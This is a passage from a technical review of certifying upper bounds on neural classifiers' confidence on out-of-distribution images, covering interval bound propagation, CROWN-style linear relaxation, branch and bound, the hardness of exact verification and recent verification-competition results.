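Bitterwolf and colleagues compute their guarantees this way. Gowal and colleagues had used the same step for label robustness and found that training with it gave a small but consistent improvement.

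The separate and joint bounds contain the same difference of centres but add different radius terms to it. For each hidden neuron $q$ with radius $r_q$, the separate bound adds $(|w_{kq}|+|w_{jq}|)\,r_q$, and the joint bound adds only $|w_{kq}-w_{jq}|\,r_q$. These terms are equal if the two weights have opposite signs, but if the weights have the same sign, the joint term is smaller by $2\min(|w_{kq}|,|w_{jq}|)\,r_q$.

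The saving has no upper limit. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix shifts all logits equally, so it changes no probability. It doesn't change any $D_{kj}$ either, because the vector cancels in $w_k - w_j$. But it does change the separate logit bounds, and a large enough vector makes them arbitrarily loose.

The drawback is the number of differences, $K(K-1)$, which is 90 for ten classes, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. They all use the same bounds on the last hidden layer, so the part that takes the most computation runs only once. Meinke and colleagues avoid the growth with a separate detector that needs only one bound.

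### From differences to a confidence

The probability of class $k$ is $1/(1+\sum_{j\ne k}\exp(f_j-f_k))$. Since $f_k - f_j \le D_{kj}$, each exponent $f_j - f_k$ is at least $-D_{kj}$. Replacing every exponent by this lower limit makes the denominator smaller and the fraction larger, so for every $x'$ in the ball

$$\max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; \max_k\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp(-D_{kj})} .$$

The right-hand side is the certified confidence bound. For ten classes with every $D_{kj}$ equal to 0.972, it is $1/(1+9e^{-0.972})$, or 22.7%, the value in the chimpanzee example. In the same symmetrical case, a threshold of 25% requires each $D_{kj}$ to be at most $\log 3$, about 1.10. The same network needs much larger logit differences on images it should recognise. For GOOD80 to give the dog a confidence that rounds to 100%, the logit for "dog" must exceed each of the other nine by more than 5.

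The bound is also sensitive to loose intervals. If each $D_{kj}$ in the symmetrical case were 9.72 instead of 0.972, the certified bound would be 99.9%, which is too high to be useful.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive the same bound as part of a more general study of the softmax. For a single class $k$, no tighter bound follows from the numbers $D_{kj}$ alone, because this one is the exact maximum when all the differences can reach their limits together. They cannot always do so. For example, suppose the three logits are $0$, $h$ and $1-h$, where $h$ runs from 0 to 1. The first logit is never larger than either of the others, so both its differences have the bound 0 and the formula gives an upper bound of 33.3% on its probability. But it equals the second logit only at $h=0$ and the third only at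 $h=1$, and its true maximum probability is 23.3%, at $h=0.5$. Wei and colleagues therefore also construct upper bounds that vary with the logits, which an optimiser can combine with other constraints on the network.

A cruder bound replaces every term in the denominator, including the 1, with the smallest exponential that occurs. This gives

$$\max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\exp\Big(\max_{k,j} D_{kj}\Big).$$

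With ten classes and every $D_{kj}$ equal to 0.972, the cruder bound gives 26.4% instead of 22.7%. It is looser because it replaces the 1 in the denominator, the term for class $k$ itself, with $e^{-0.972}$, or 0.38.

The cruder bound can be much looser when the differences are unequal. Suppose one of ten logits is $3u$, eight are $1.5u$ and the last is 0, with $u$ between 0 and 1. The finer bound is 35.3%, which the network reaches at $u = 1$. The cruder bound is $e^3/10$, or 201%. It exceeds 100% whenever the bound on any difference is above $\log K$, about 2.3 for ten classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues report guarantees with the finer bound but build their training loss on the cruder one, because the finer one caused numerical problems while the differences were still huge.

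### A network with two hidden neurons

A small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes shows each source of error separately:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad f_1 = 2h_1+h_2,\quad f_2 = h_1 .$$

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −0.5 to 0.5. The resulting box is the l∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the origin, without the pixel limits.

The ReLU inputs, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, both lie between −1 and 1, so the outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both lie between 0 and 1. IBP then puts $f_1$ between 0 and 3, and $f_2$ between 0 and 1. Each quantity by itself reaches both ends of its interval, except $f_1$, whose true maximum is 2.

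Subtracting the separate bounds gives $f_1 - f_2 \le 3 - 0 = 3$. The joint bound uses the difference $f_1 - f_2 = h_1 + h_2$ directly and gives $f_1 - f_2 \le 2$. Since $f_2 - f_1 = -(h_1+h_2)$ is never positive, class 2 never has more than 50% and class 1 determines the confidence.

We can find the true maximum of $h_1+h_2$ by looking at which neurons are active. If both are, the sum is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 1. If only one is, the sum is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, which is also at most 1.

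| Method | Bound on $f_1-f_2$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logit bounds | 3 | 95.3% |
| Joint bound through the last layer | 2 | 88.1% |
| True maximum | 1 | 73.1% |

With a threshold of 80%, the low-confidence guarantee is true for this ball, but IBP cannot prove it even with the joint bound.

The remaining gap arises because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both reach their maximum at the same input: $h_1$ equals 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, and $h_2$ equals 1 only when $x_2$ is −0.5. The pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ that the network can produce fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. IBP encloses this triangle in a square and takes its bound from the square's fourth corner, $(1,1)$, which no input produces.

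The gap comes from enclosing the output of an affine layer in a box, and it remains even without the ReLUs. If $h_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1-x_2$, the difference $f_1-f_2$ is $2x_1$, with a maximum of 1, but IBP still returns 2. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) notes that IBP is the only relaxation among those studied that loses precision at affine layers. The others keep the equation $y = Wx + b$ and approximate only the ReLUs. With the ReLUs restored in this example, linear relaxation lowers the bound from 2 to 1.5.

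### How the intervals widen with depth and width

In a deeper network the same error recurs at each layer, and the errors multiply. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues call this the wrapping effect in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024). The term comes from the numerical study of differential equations, where the effect has long been a problem.

Rotation gives the simplest case. If the first layer rotates a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both coordinates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result extends from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$. A second layer that reverses the rotation restores the original square, but IBP rotates the larger box and encloses the result in another upright box, so it returns intervals from −2 to 2. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

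Krukowski and colleagues analysed layers that apply a random rotation or reflection to $n$ coordinates. Each layer multiplies the width of the IBP box by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. The range of the true outputs widens by this factor only at the first layer, because a sequence of rotations and reflections is itself a rotation or reflection. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8. For inputs between −1 and 1, the true outputs after five layers range over about ±8, while the IBP bounds are about ±32,000.

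These layers are linear. The ReLUs between them never widen an interval, and they shrink any interval that extends below zero. If the upper bound on a neuron's input is negative, the neuron outputs 0 throughout the ball and adds no width to the next layer's intervals. If this holds for every neuron in a layer and no connections skip that layer, the network's output is constant over the ball and IBP computes it exactly.

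*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses the same facts to show that deleting connections tightens the bounds. An interval's width is multiplied by the absolute value of each weight it passes through, so every nonzero weight carries some width forward. Deleting one strictly narrows the interval of any output it influences, provided the neuron feeding it varies over the ball and no ReLU on the way to the output is inactive or constant. This narrowing is no longer guaranteed if the remaining weights are retrained, but in the paper's experiments the bounds were still substantially narrower after retraining.

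In ordinary networks the widening usually dominates. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), in which an exact solver needs neuron bounds as input, reports that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. According to Meinke and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use rather shallow networks because IBP would have been too loose on deeper ones.

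Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the looseness by a ratio, the tightness $\tau_{\text{IBP}}$. It is the width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is nearly useless as a description of the true range. For a network of $L$ linear layers without ReLUs, the two radii for an input ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are

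$$\big|W_L\cdots W_1\big|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1 \quad\text{(true)},\qquad |W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1\quad\text{(IBP)},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The true radius multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel before the absolute value. IBP takes absolute values first, and nothing can cancel afterwards. In the linear version of the two-neuron example, the contributions of $x_2$ to $f_1-f_2$ through the two hidden neurons are $+1$ and $-1$. They cancel in truth but add up to 2 in IBP, which halves the tightness.

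This also explains the effect of width. With random weights, the contributions of one input through $d$ hidden neurons have random signs, so their sum typically grows like $\sqrt d$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $d$. For two layers with Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the expected widths is

$$\tau_{\text{IBP}}(d) = \frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac d2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

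where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. One hidden neuron gives 1, two give 0.79, and 500 give 0.056. In a deeper network the ratio is at most $\tau_{\text{IBP}}(d)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, where $d$ is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For six layers with 500 neurons each, the expected IBP interval is more than 5,000 times as wide as it needs to be.

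Adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer linear network with random weights raises the tightness by a factor of only about $\sqrt2$. About half the hidden neurons are inactive at any given input, and the rest behave like a linear network of half the width.

### When interval bounds are exact

The two formulas for the radii also show when IBP is exact. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and each output, the nonzero contributions through the hidden neurons all have the same sign. IBP doesn't account for cancellation between these contributions, and under this condition none occurs. Networks without negative weights meet the condition, but they can represent only a limited range of functions.

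Other networks can also meet the condition, but it severely restricts the signs in their combined matrix. If all the weights and all the entries of that matrix are nonzero, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. For the confidence bound, the relevant outputs are the differences between logits, so the condition applies to the rows $w_k - w_j$.

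IBP bounds need not be as loose on trained networks as on random ones. Mao and colleagues estimated the tightness of these bounds for a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network by fixing the pattern of active ReLUs at each image. After training on the worst points found by an attack, the tightness was 0.001 for a radius of 2/255 and 0.007 for 8/255. After training on IBP bounds, it was 0.803 and 0.977. Gowal and colleagues had already seen the same effect in proofs. For their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP proved that at most 68.44% of test images could be misclassified somewhere in their balls. A far slower solver that aims for exact answers lowered this bound only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with a bound of 55.88% from IBP and 49.98% from the solver.

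These results are about labels, and a low-confidence guarantee does not require high tightness. Multiplying the last layer by a constant scales the true and IBP widths equally, so their ratio stays the same, but it also scales the bounds $D_{kj}$. If the last layer of the two-neuron network is multiplied by 0.1, the joint bound falls from 2 to 0.2 and the certified confidence falls from 88.1% to 55.0%, while the true maximum becomes 52.5%. The certified bound is now close to the two-class minimum of 50%, although the tightness is still one half. But the same multiplication also lowers the confidence on images that the classifier should accept. A useful network therefore needs one set of weights that gives small logit differences around OOD images and large ones around images of its own classes.

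There are both positive and negative theoretical results on whether ReLU networks can do this in a way that IBP can verify. For some functions, no such network exists. However, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that any increasing function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces has a ReLU network on which IBP is exact for every interval. The network adds up ramps that rise from zero to a fixed height and stay there. On any interval, all the ramps reach their highest value at the right-hand end, so IBP combines values that occur at the same input.

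The obvious way to write $|x|$ as a ReLU network is $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. When $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but IBP returns 0 to 2 because it adds the maximums of the two terms, which occur at opposite ends of the interval. Mirman and colleagues proved that no rearrangement of the network removes this problem completely.

Their main theorem applies this to classification. Even for a data set of three points on a line, there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove every robustness statement in a complete specification, which includes intervals arbitrarily close to the border between two labels. For networks with one hidden layer, IBP can fail even when there are gaps between the regions. If nine points are spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, no such network, however wide, lets IBP prove robustness within a radius of 0.5 around every point.

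Networks with more layers can avoid this obstacle if a small error is allowed. Baader and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every error $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within $\delta$ of the function's true range on every box in the region. This is compatible with the impossibility result because a continuous function is close to zero near the points where it changes sign, so even a small error there leaves the sign undetermined.

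Low-confidence guarantees can tolerate the small approximation error $\delta$ that the theorem allows. For any finite collection of balls around OOD images that contain no training image, there is a continuous function whose logits are all zero on the balls and strongly favour the correct class at each training image. Applied to this function with $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem gives a network with every $D_{kj}$ at most 0.02 on each ball, so with ten classes its certified confidence bound is at most 10.2%. In principle, such guarantees are still possible with rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for floating-point arithmetic, in which the interval bounds match the range of the rounded target function exactly.

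So the looseness of IBP does not by itself rule out a classifier with strong guarantees and high confidence on its own classes. But these theorems construct a network for an already specified function, and they do not ensure that the network classifies new images correctly. Hwang and colleagues point out that the construction over the real numbers also needs very large weights. Converting an existing classifier is also hard in general. Mirman and colleagues cite a result that turning an arbitrary network into one that IBP can analyse is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

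## Linear relaxation and exact methods

One can compute tighter bounds than IBP does without changing the network. For the two-neuron network, IBP gave an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is 1. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of two constants, so contributions that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. Exact methods divide the problem into cases until no approximation is left.

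### A triangle around each ReLU

Write $z$ for the number that enters a ReLU and $h = \max(0,z)$ for the number that leaves it. Suppose an earlier computation has shown that $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ over the ball. If $l \ge 0$, the output is always $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it is always zero. Such a ReLU is *stable*: it is linear over the whole ball and needs no approximation. An *unstable* ReLU has $l < 0 < u$, and for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 it satisfies

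$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, 0 at $l$ and $u$ at $u$. Any other line that stays above the ReLU on this interval is at least as high at every point in it, so this one is the best choice. No lower line is best for every $z$, because the line with $\alpha = 0$ is exact for negative $z$ and too low for positive $z$, while the line with $\alpha = 1$ is exact for positive $z$ and too low for negative $z$.

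The inequalities $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, together with the upper line, enclose a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. IBP in effect uses a rectangle of width $u-l$ and height $u$. For $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the triangle's area is 0.5 and the rectangle's is 2.

### Substituting back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use such lines to bound a whole network. Their method, CROWN, starts at the output and works backwards. The difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, $f_k - f_j = \sum_q c_q h_q + d$. To bound it from above, replace $h_q$ by its upper line where $c_q$ is positive and by its lower line where $c_q$ is negative:

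$$\sum_q c_q h_q \;\le\; \sum_{c_q \ge 0} c_q\,\frac{u_q(z_q-l_q)}{u_q-l_q} \;+\; \sum_{c_q<0} c_q\,\alpha_q z_q .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the $z_q$, and each $z_q$ is an affine function of the layer below. Substituting these functions and collecting terms gives a weighted sum over that layer. Repeating this step until only inputs are left gives a bound $a\cdot x' + e$ that holds for every $x'$ in the ball. A single IBP step then gives the bound's exact maximum over the ball, which without the pixel limits is $a\cdot x + \varepsilon\sum_i |a_i| + e$.

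Collecting the terms before taking absolute values lets positive and negative contributions cancel, so the result is exact if every ReLU is stable.

In the two-neuron network, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU is at most $z/2+0.5$. Then

$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac12+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+\frac12 \;=\; x_1+1 \;\le\; 1.5 .$$

The certified confidence bound falls from 88.1% to 81.8%, compared with a true maximum of 73.1%. The input $x_2$ has dropped out, as it does in the network when both neurons are active.

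The method needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. IBP can supply them with little computation. For tighter values, CROWN treats each neuron as an output and runs a backward pass for it, so a network with ten thousand hidden neurons needs about ten thousand passes. Zhang and colleagues report that this takes about a minute on one processor core for a network of that size. *DeepPoly* is another name for bounds of this kind, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) lists CROWN and DeepPoly as a single method.

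### Choosing the lower slopes

The slopes $\alpha_q$ matter wherever a coefficient is negative. In the same network, if both neurons have slope $\alpha$, the bound on $f_2-f_1 = -h_1-h_2$ is $-2\alpha x_1$, whose maximum over the box is $\alpha$. The true maximum of $f_2-f_1$ is 0, so a slope of 0 gives the exact value and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 1. IBP also gives 0 here, so linear relaxation with a badly chosen slope can be looser than IBP.

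Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which means a slope of 0.5 in this example. CROWN allows the lower line's slope to be chosen separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues found that this increased by up to 26% the distance within which they could certify a label. A simple rule is to minimise the area between the two lines, which gives $\alpha=1$ when $u > -l$ and $\alpha=0$ when $u < -l$. This rule is applied to each neuron separately and does not account for the effect on the final bound.

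Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can instead adjust the slopes by gradient descent to lower the final bound. The bound is valid whenever the program stops. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this kind of gradient procedure on graphics processors. The technique is now called α-CROWN.

### The linear program and its limit

Backward substitution uses one lower line per neuron, but a linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle at once. It maximises $f_k-f_j$ over the inputs and the values $z$ and $h$ of every neuron, subject to the box, the affine equations between layers and the three sides of each triangle. By linear programming duality, the best slopes for backward substitution give the same value as this program if $l$ and $u$ stay fixed. If gradient descent also improves the intermediate bounds, it can do better than the usual linear program, as the α,β-CROWN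 team notes in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much solving the relaxed problem exactly would help. They showed that the existing methods based on linear programming all fit one framework, then used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best bound that framework allows for ReLU networks. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, trained normally or for robustness, this bound only slightly narrowed the gap between the certificates and the attacks. Most of the remaining looseness therefore came from the triangle relaxation, and better solvers could not remove it.

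In the two-neuron network, the linear program also returns 1.5, at the input $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=0$. It sets $h_1=h_2=0.75$ there, although both neurons actually output 0.5. It can do this because each value lies inside its neuron's triangle and no constraint prevents both from being too high at once.

This limit applies to relaxations that describe each ReLU only through the single number entering it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relating the ReLU's output to all the inputs of its neuron. In the example, $x_1$ never exceeds 0.5 and $x_2$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so

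$$h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)\le 0.5+x_2,\qquad h_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2)\le 0.5-x_2 .$$

Adding the two gives $h_1+h_2\le 1$, which is exact. A neuron with many inputs has too many inequalities of this type to list, so an algorithm must search for the useful ones. Other methods, such as kPoly and PRIMA, describe several ReLUs jointly.

### Bounding the confidence directly

The certified confidence bound can use the differences $D_{kj}$ from linear relaxation directly. With more than two classes, this can discard information, as it did for the logits $0$, $h$ and $1-h$, where the formula gave 33.3% for the first class instead of 23.3%.

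A better way is to maximise the log-probability itself,

$$\log p_k = f_k - \log\sum_{j} e^{f_j}.$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so $\log p_k$ is concave in the logits. Every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is also a global maximum. The triangle constraints define a convex set, so maximising $\log p_k$ over that set is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

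It is also possible to stay with linear functions. Choose nonnegative weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that sum to one. Since the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms:

$$\log\sum_l e^{f_l}=\log\sum_l \pi_l\,\frac{e^{f_l}}{\pi_l}\;\ge\;\sum_l \pi_l f_l + H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_l \pi_l\log\pi_l ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the weights. Subtracting both sides from $f_k$ gives

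$$\log p_k \;\le\; \sum_l \pi_l\,(f_k-f_l) - H(\pi).$$

The two sides are equal when the weights are the softmax probabilities of the logits. For the logits $0$, $h$ and $1-h$, equal weights bound the first class's log-probability above by $-\tfrac13-\log 3$ for every $h$, so its probability is at most 23.9%. The weights 0.233, 0.384 and 0.384 lower this bound to 23.3%, which is the exact maximum.

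The right-hand side is linear in the logits, so backward substitution can start from it just as it starts from $f_k-f_j$. Ten classes then need ten passes from the output instead of ninety. The bound is sound for any choice of weights, and gradient descent can adjust the weights together with the slopes. If the optimisation succeeds, the result equals the maximum of $\log p_k$ over the relaxed set. It is never worse than the bound from separate differences over the same set, because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima.

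With fixed weights, a verifier made for label margins can also check a low-confidence guarantee. It is enough to show, for every class $k$ and every input in the ball, that

$$\sum_l \pi_l\,(f_k-f_l)\;\le\;\log\tau+H(\pi).$$

With ten classes, $\tau=25\%$ and equal weights, the test requires that no logit exceed the average of all ten by more than 0.92. A network can fail this test and still satisfy the guarantee, in which case it may pass with other weights.

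### Several softmax outputs at once

The log-probability is no longer enough when a quantity combines several softmax outputs. An ensemble, for example, averages the probabilities of several networks, and the logarithm of an average is not a sum of the separate log-probabilities. Wei and colleagues derive bounds for such cases. Let $\underline p$ and $\overline p$ be constant lower and upper bounds on $p_k$, and let $q=\sum_j\exp(f_j-f_k)$, so that $p_k=1/q$. Because $1/q$ is convex in $q$, it lies below the straight line between its end values, and therefore

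$$p_k\;\le\;\overline p+\underline p-\overline p\,\underline p\;q .$$

Since $q$ is convex in the logits, the right-hand side is concave, as an optimiser needs for an upper bound. Drawing the straight line in terms of $\log p_k$ instead gives

$$p_k\;\le\;\underline p+(\overline p-\underline p)\,\frac{\log p_k-\log\underline p}{\log\overline p-\log\underline p},$$

which Wei and colleagues prove is never looser than the first. The three-logit example shows the differences:

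| Method | Highest probability of the first class |
|---|---|
| Constant bound from the differences | 33.3% |
| Straight line in $q$ | 26.6% |
| Straight line in $\log p_k$ | 25.0% |
| True maximum | 23.3% |

For one class of one network, maximising $\log p_k$ directly is better than either, because the last bound peaks at the same logits and adds an error. Earlier work on transformers used purely linear softmax bounds. When Wei and colleagues tested synthetic logits that gave the class in question a low probability, the earlier linear upper bound was on average at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant bound.

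The new bounds were tested on ensembles of five networks. For each of 100 test images, the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs was used to bound how bad the ensemble's probabilities could become within a ball around the image. One measure was the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so lower is better. On handwritten digits, it averaged 0.105 for unchanged images. For changes of up to 2/256, the certified worst case was 0.265 with the earlier linear bounds and 0.251 with the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the average for unchanged images was 1.538, and the corresponding certified values were 2.118 with the earlier bounds, 2.028 with the new ones, and 2.014 with another combination of the new bounds.

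These gains are small and took about five to eight times as long to compute. At 3/256, even the best certified value for CIFAR-10 was 2.433, which is worse than the 2.303 an ensemble would score by giving every class 10%. The experiment also concerned the opposite danger, a low probability for the correct class on an ordinary image, but the same upper bounds could limit an ensemble's confidence on an OOD image.

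### Splitting the problem into cases

For an 80% confidence threshold, the two-neuron network must satisfy $f_1-f_2\le\log 4\approx 1.386$. The relaxation's upper bound of 1.5 exceeds this limit, so it does not determine whether the network meets the condition. Branch and bound then splits the problem and bounds each part separately.

One way is to cut the input box. In the half with $x_2\ge0$, the first ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 1 and the second's between −1 and 0.5. The upper lines are lower than before, and the same calculation gives

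$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;x_1+\tfrac13x_2+\tfrac23\;\le\;1.334 .$$

By symmetry the other half has the same bound. The confidence is therefore at most 79.2% everywhere, and one cut has proved the guarantee.

Another way is to split on a neuron. Where $x_1+x_2\le0$, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. Where $x_1+x_2\ge0$, the first neuron is exactly linear but the bound is still 1.5, so we must also split on the second neuron. If the second neuron is active, the sum is $2x_1$, and if it is inactive, the sum is $x_1+x_2$. Both are at most 1, so the three cases together give the exact maximum.

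Splitting the input region into smaller boxes works well when the network has few inputs. An image has thousands, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes input splitting for control problems, where one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

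Neuron splitting is complete because $N$ unstable ReLUs give at most $2^N$ cases, and the network is affine in each. For a label margin, each final case is a linear program. For confidence, each final case requires maximising the concave function $\log p_k$ over a polytope, which a solver can do to any desired accuracy. Branch and bound can therefore settle low-confidence guarantees too, except when the true maximum is so close to $\tau$ that the solver can't numerically tell them apart. In practice, branch and bound never reaches most of the final cases, because the bound on a larger case already settles them.

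Solving a linear program for every case would be slow. Suppose a case requires $z\ge0$ for some neuron. For any $\beta\ge0$, adding $\beta z$ to the quantity being maximised never lowers it on inputs in that case, so the maximum of the sum is still a valid upper bound. Backward substitution can include this term, and gradient descent can choose $\beta$. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), β-CROWN avoids the linear programs this way and bounds thousands of cases in parallel.

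Mixed-integer programming leaves the splitting to a general solver. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

If $a=1$, the constraints force $h=z$, and if $a=0$, they force $h=0$. Allowing $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again, so the solver starts there and then branches on $a$. MIPVerify, a verifier of this type, is sound and complete, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

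### Why exact answers can take so long

The running time of every known exact verification algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that exact verification is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties. An efficient method for it would therefore also give an efficient way to solve problems such as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms.

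The connection is easy to build for low-confidence guarantees. Let each input $x_i$ run from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the ReLU

$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big)$$

outputs 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Let $s$ be the sum of these outputs over all clauses, plus $\min(x_i,1-x_i)$ for every variable, which two ReLUs can compute and which penalises values between 0 and 1. Now take a two-class network with logits $\max(0,1-s)$ and 0.

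If some assignment satisfies every clause, then $s=0$ there and the confidence reaches 73.1%. If none does, then rounding any input to the nearest assignment gives one that violates some clause. The penalties add back whatever that clause's ReLU loses through the rounding distances, so $s\ge1$ everywhere and the confidence is exactly 50% on the whole box. A verifier that could always distinguish a maximum confidence of 50% from one of 73% would therefore solve 3-SAT.

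*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in a single hidden layer. It is meant to test verifiers on problems with known answers. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify.

### What current verifiers can do

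Kaulen and colleagues report that the annual competition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. By 2026 it had grown to 13 ranked tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes, split constraints and branch and bound with additional inequalities, came first in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. Vibecheck followed with 3,108 and PyRAT with 2,679. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

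The SuperSimple entry shows how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them decides the property. Without splitting, it proved 544 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat understates what linear relaxation can prove, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

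Almost all the image benchmarks concern labels. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves proving an upper bound on a classifier's confidence. The closest is an object-detection task in which a confidence score must stay *above* a threshold. The file format is no longer an obstacle, because the version introduced in 2026 can express nonlinear conditions. PyRAT also accepts networks with a softmax. But the competition results provide little evidence of how well these tools would prove that a confidence stays low.

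Most existing tools for confidence properties check what a network does when its confidence is *high*. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) check whether any input with confidence above $\kappa$ has a close neighbour with a different label. They compare two copies of the network in the verifier Marabou, over the whole input space instead of one ball. Their networks had at most 50 neurons and classified tabular data such as credit records. For a network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, with a confidence threshold of 99%, they found pairs of people who differed in ethnicity and got different labels. They proved that no such pairs existed at 99.9%, which took almost three hours.

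Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so Athavale and colleagues replaced the softmax with an approximation. They first bound the probability of class $k$ by comparing its logit with the largest of the others,

$$p_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\max_{j\ne k}f_j-f_k\big)},$$

and then replace this curve with 35 line segments. With two classes, only the error from the segments remains. With ten, the total error can reach 51 percentage points. For the top class the right-hand side is always at least 50%, so this approximation can never prove a confidence bound below 50%.

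Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use a simpler condition that is also more precise. If class $k$ has a probability of at least $\delta$, no other class can have more than $1-\delta$, and so

$$f_k-f_j\;\ge\;\log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\text{for every } j\ne k .$$

They use it to check that a compressed network gives the same label as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least $\delta$. Their tool certified 327% more of these queries than α,β-CROWN. But for $\delta\le\tfrac12$ the top class always meets the condition, so the condition cannot prove low confidence either. With ten classes, it is weak even at $\delta=80\%$, because a logit that leads each of the other nine by 1.39 meets it with a confidence of only about 31%. The entropy bound is not limited to $\delta>\tfrac12$, because its weights can cover all the classes.

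*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses mixed-integer programming to find the lowest confidence above which a given kind of change cannot alter the label. *VeriFlow* (2024) also includes a confidence threshold in the property it verifies, but searches only in-distribution inputs. Berrada and colleagues' method remains closest to the low-confidence guarantee, since it takes that guarantee as a specification and also covers networks with random weights.

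### When a tighter method is worth its cost

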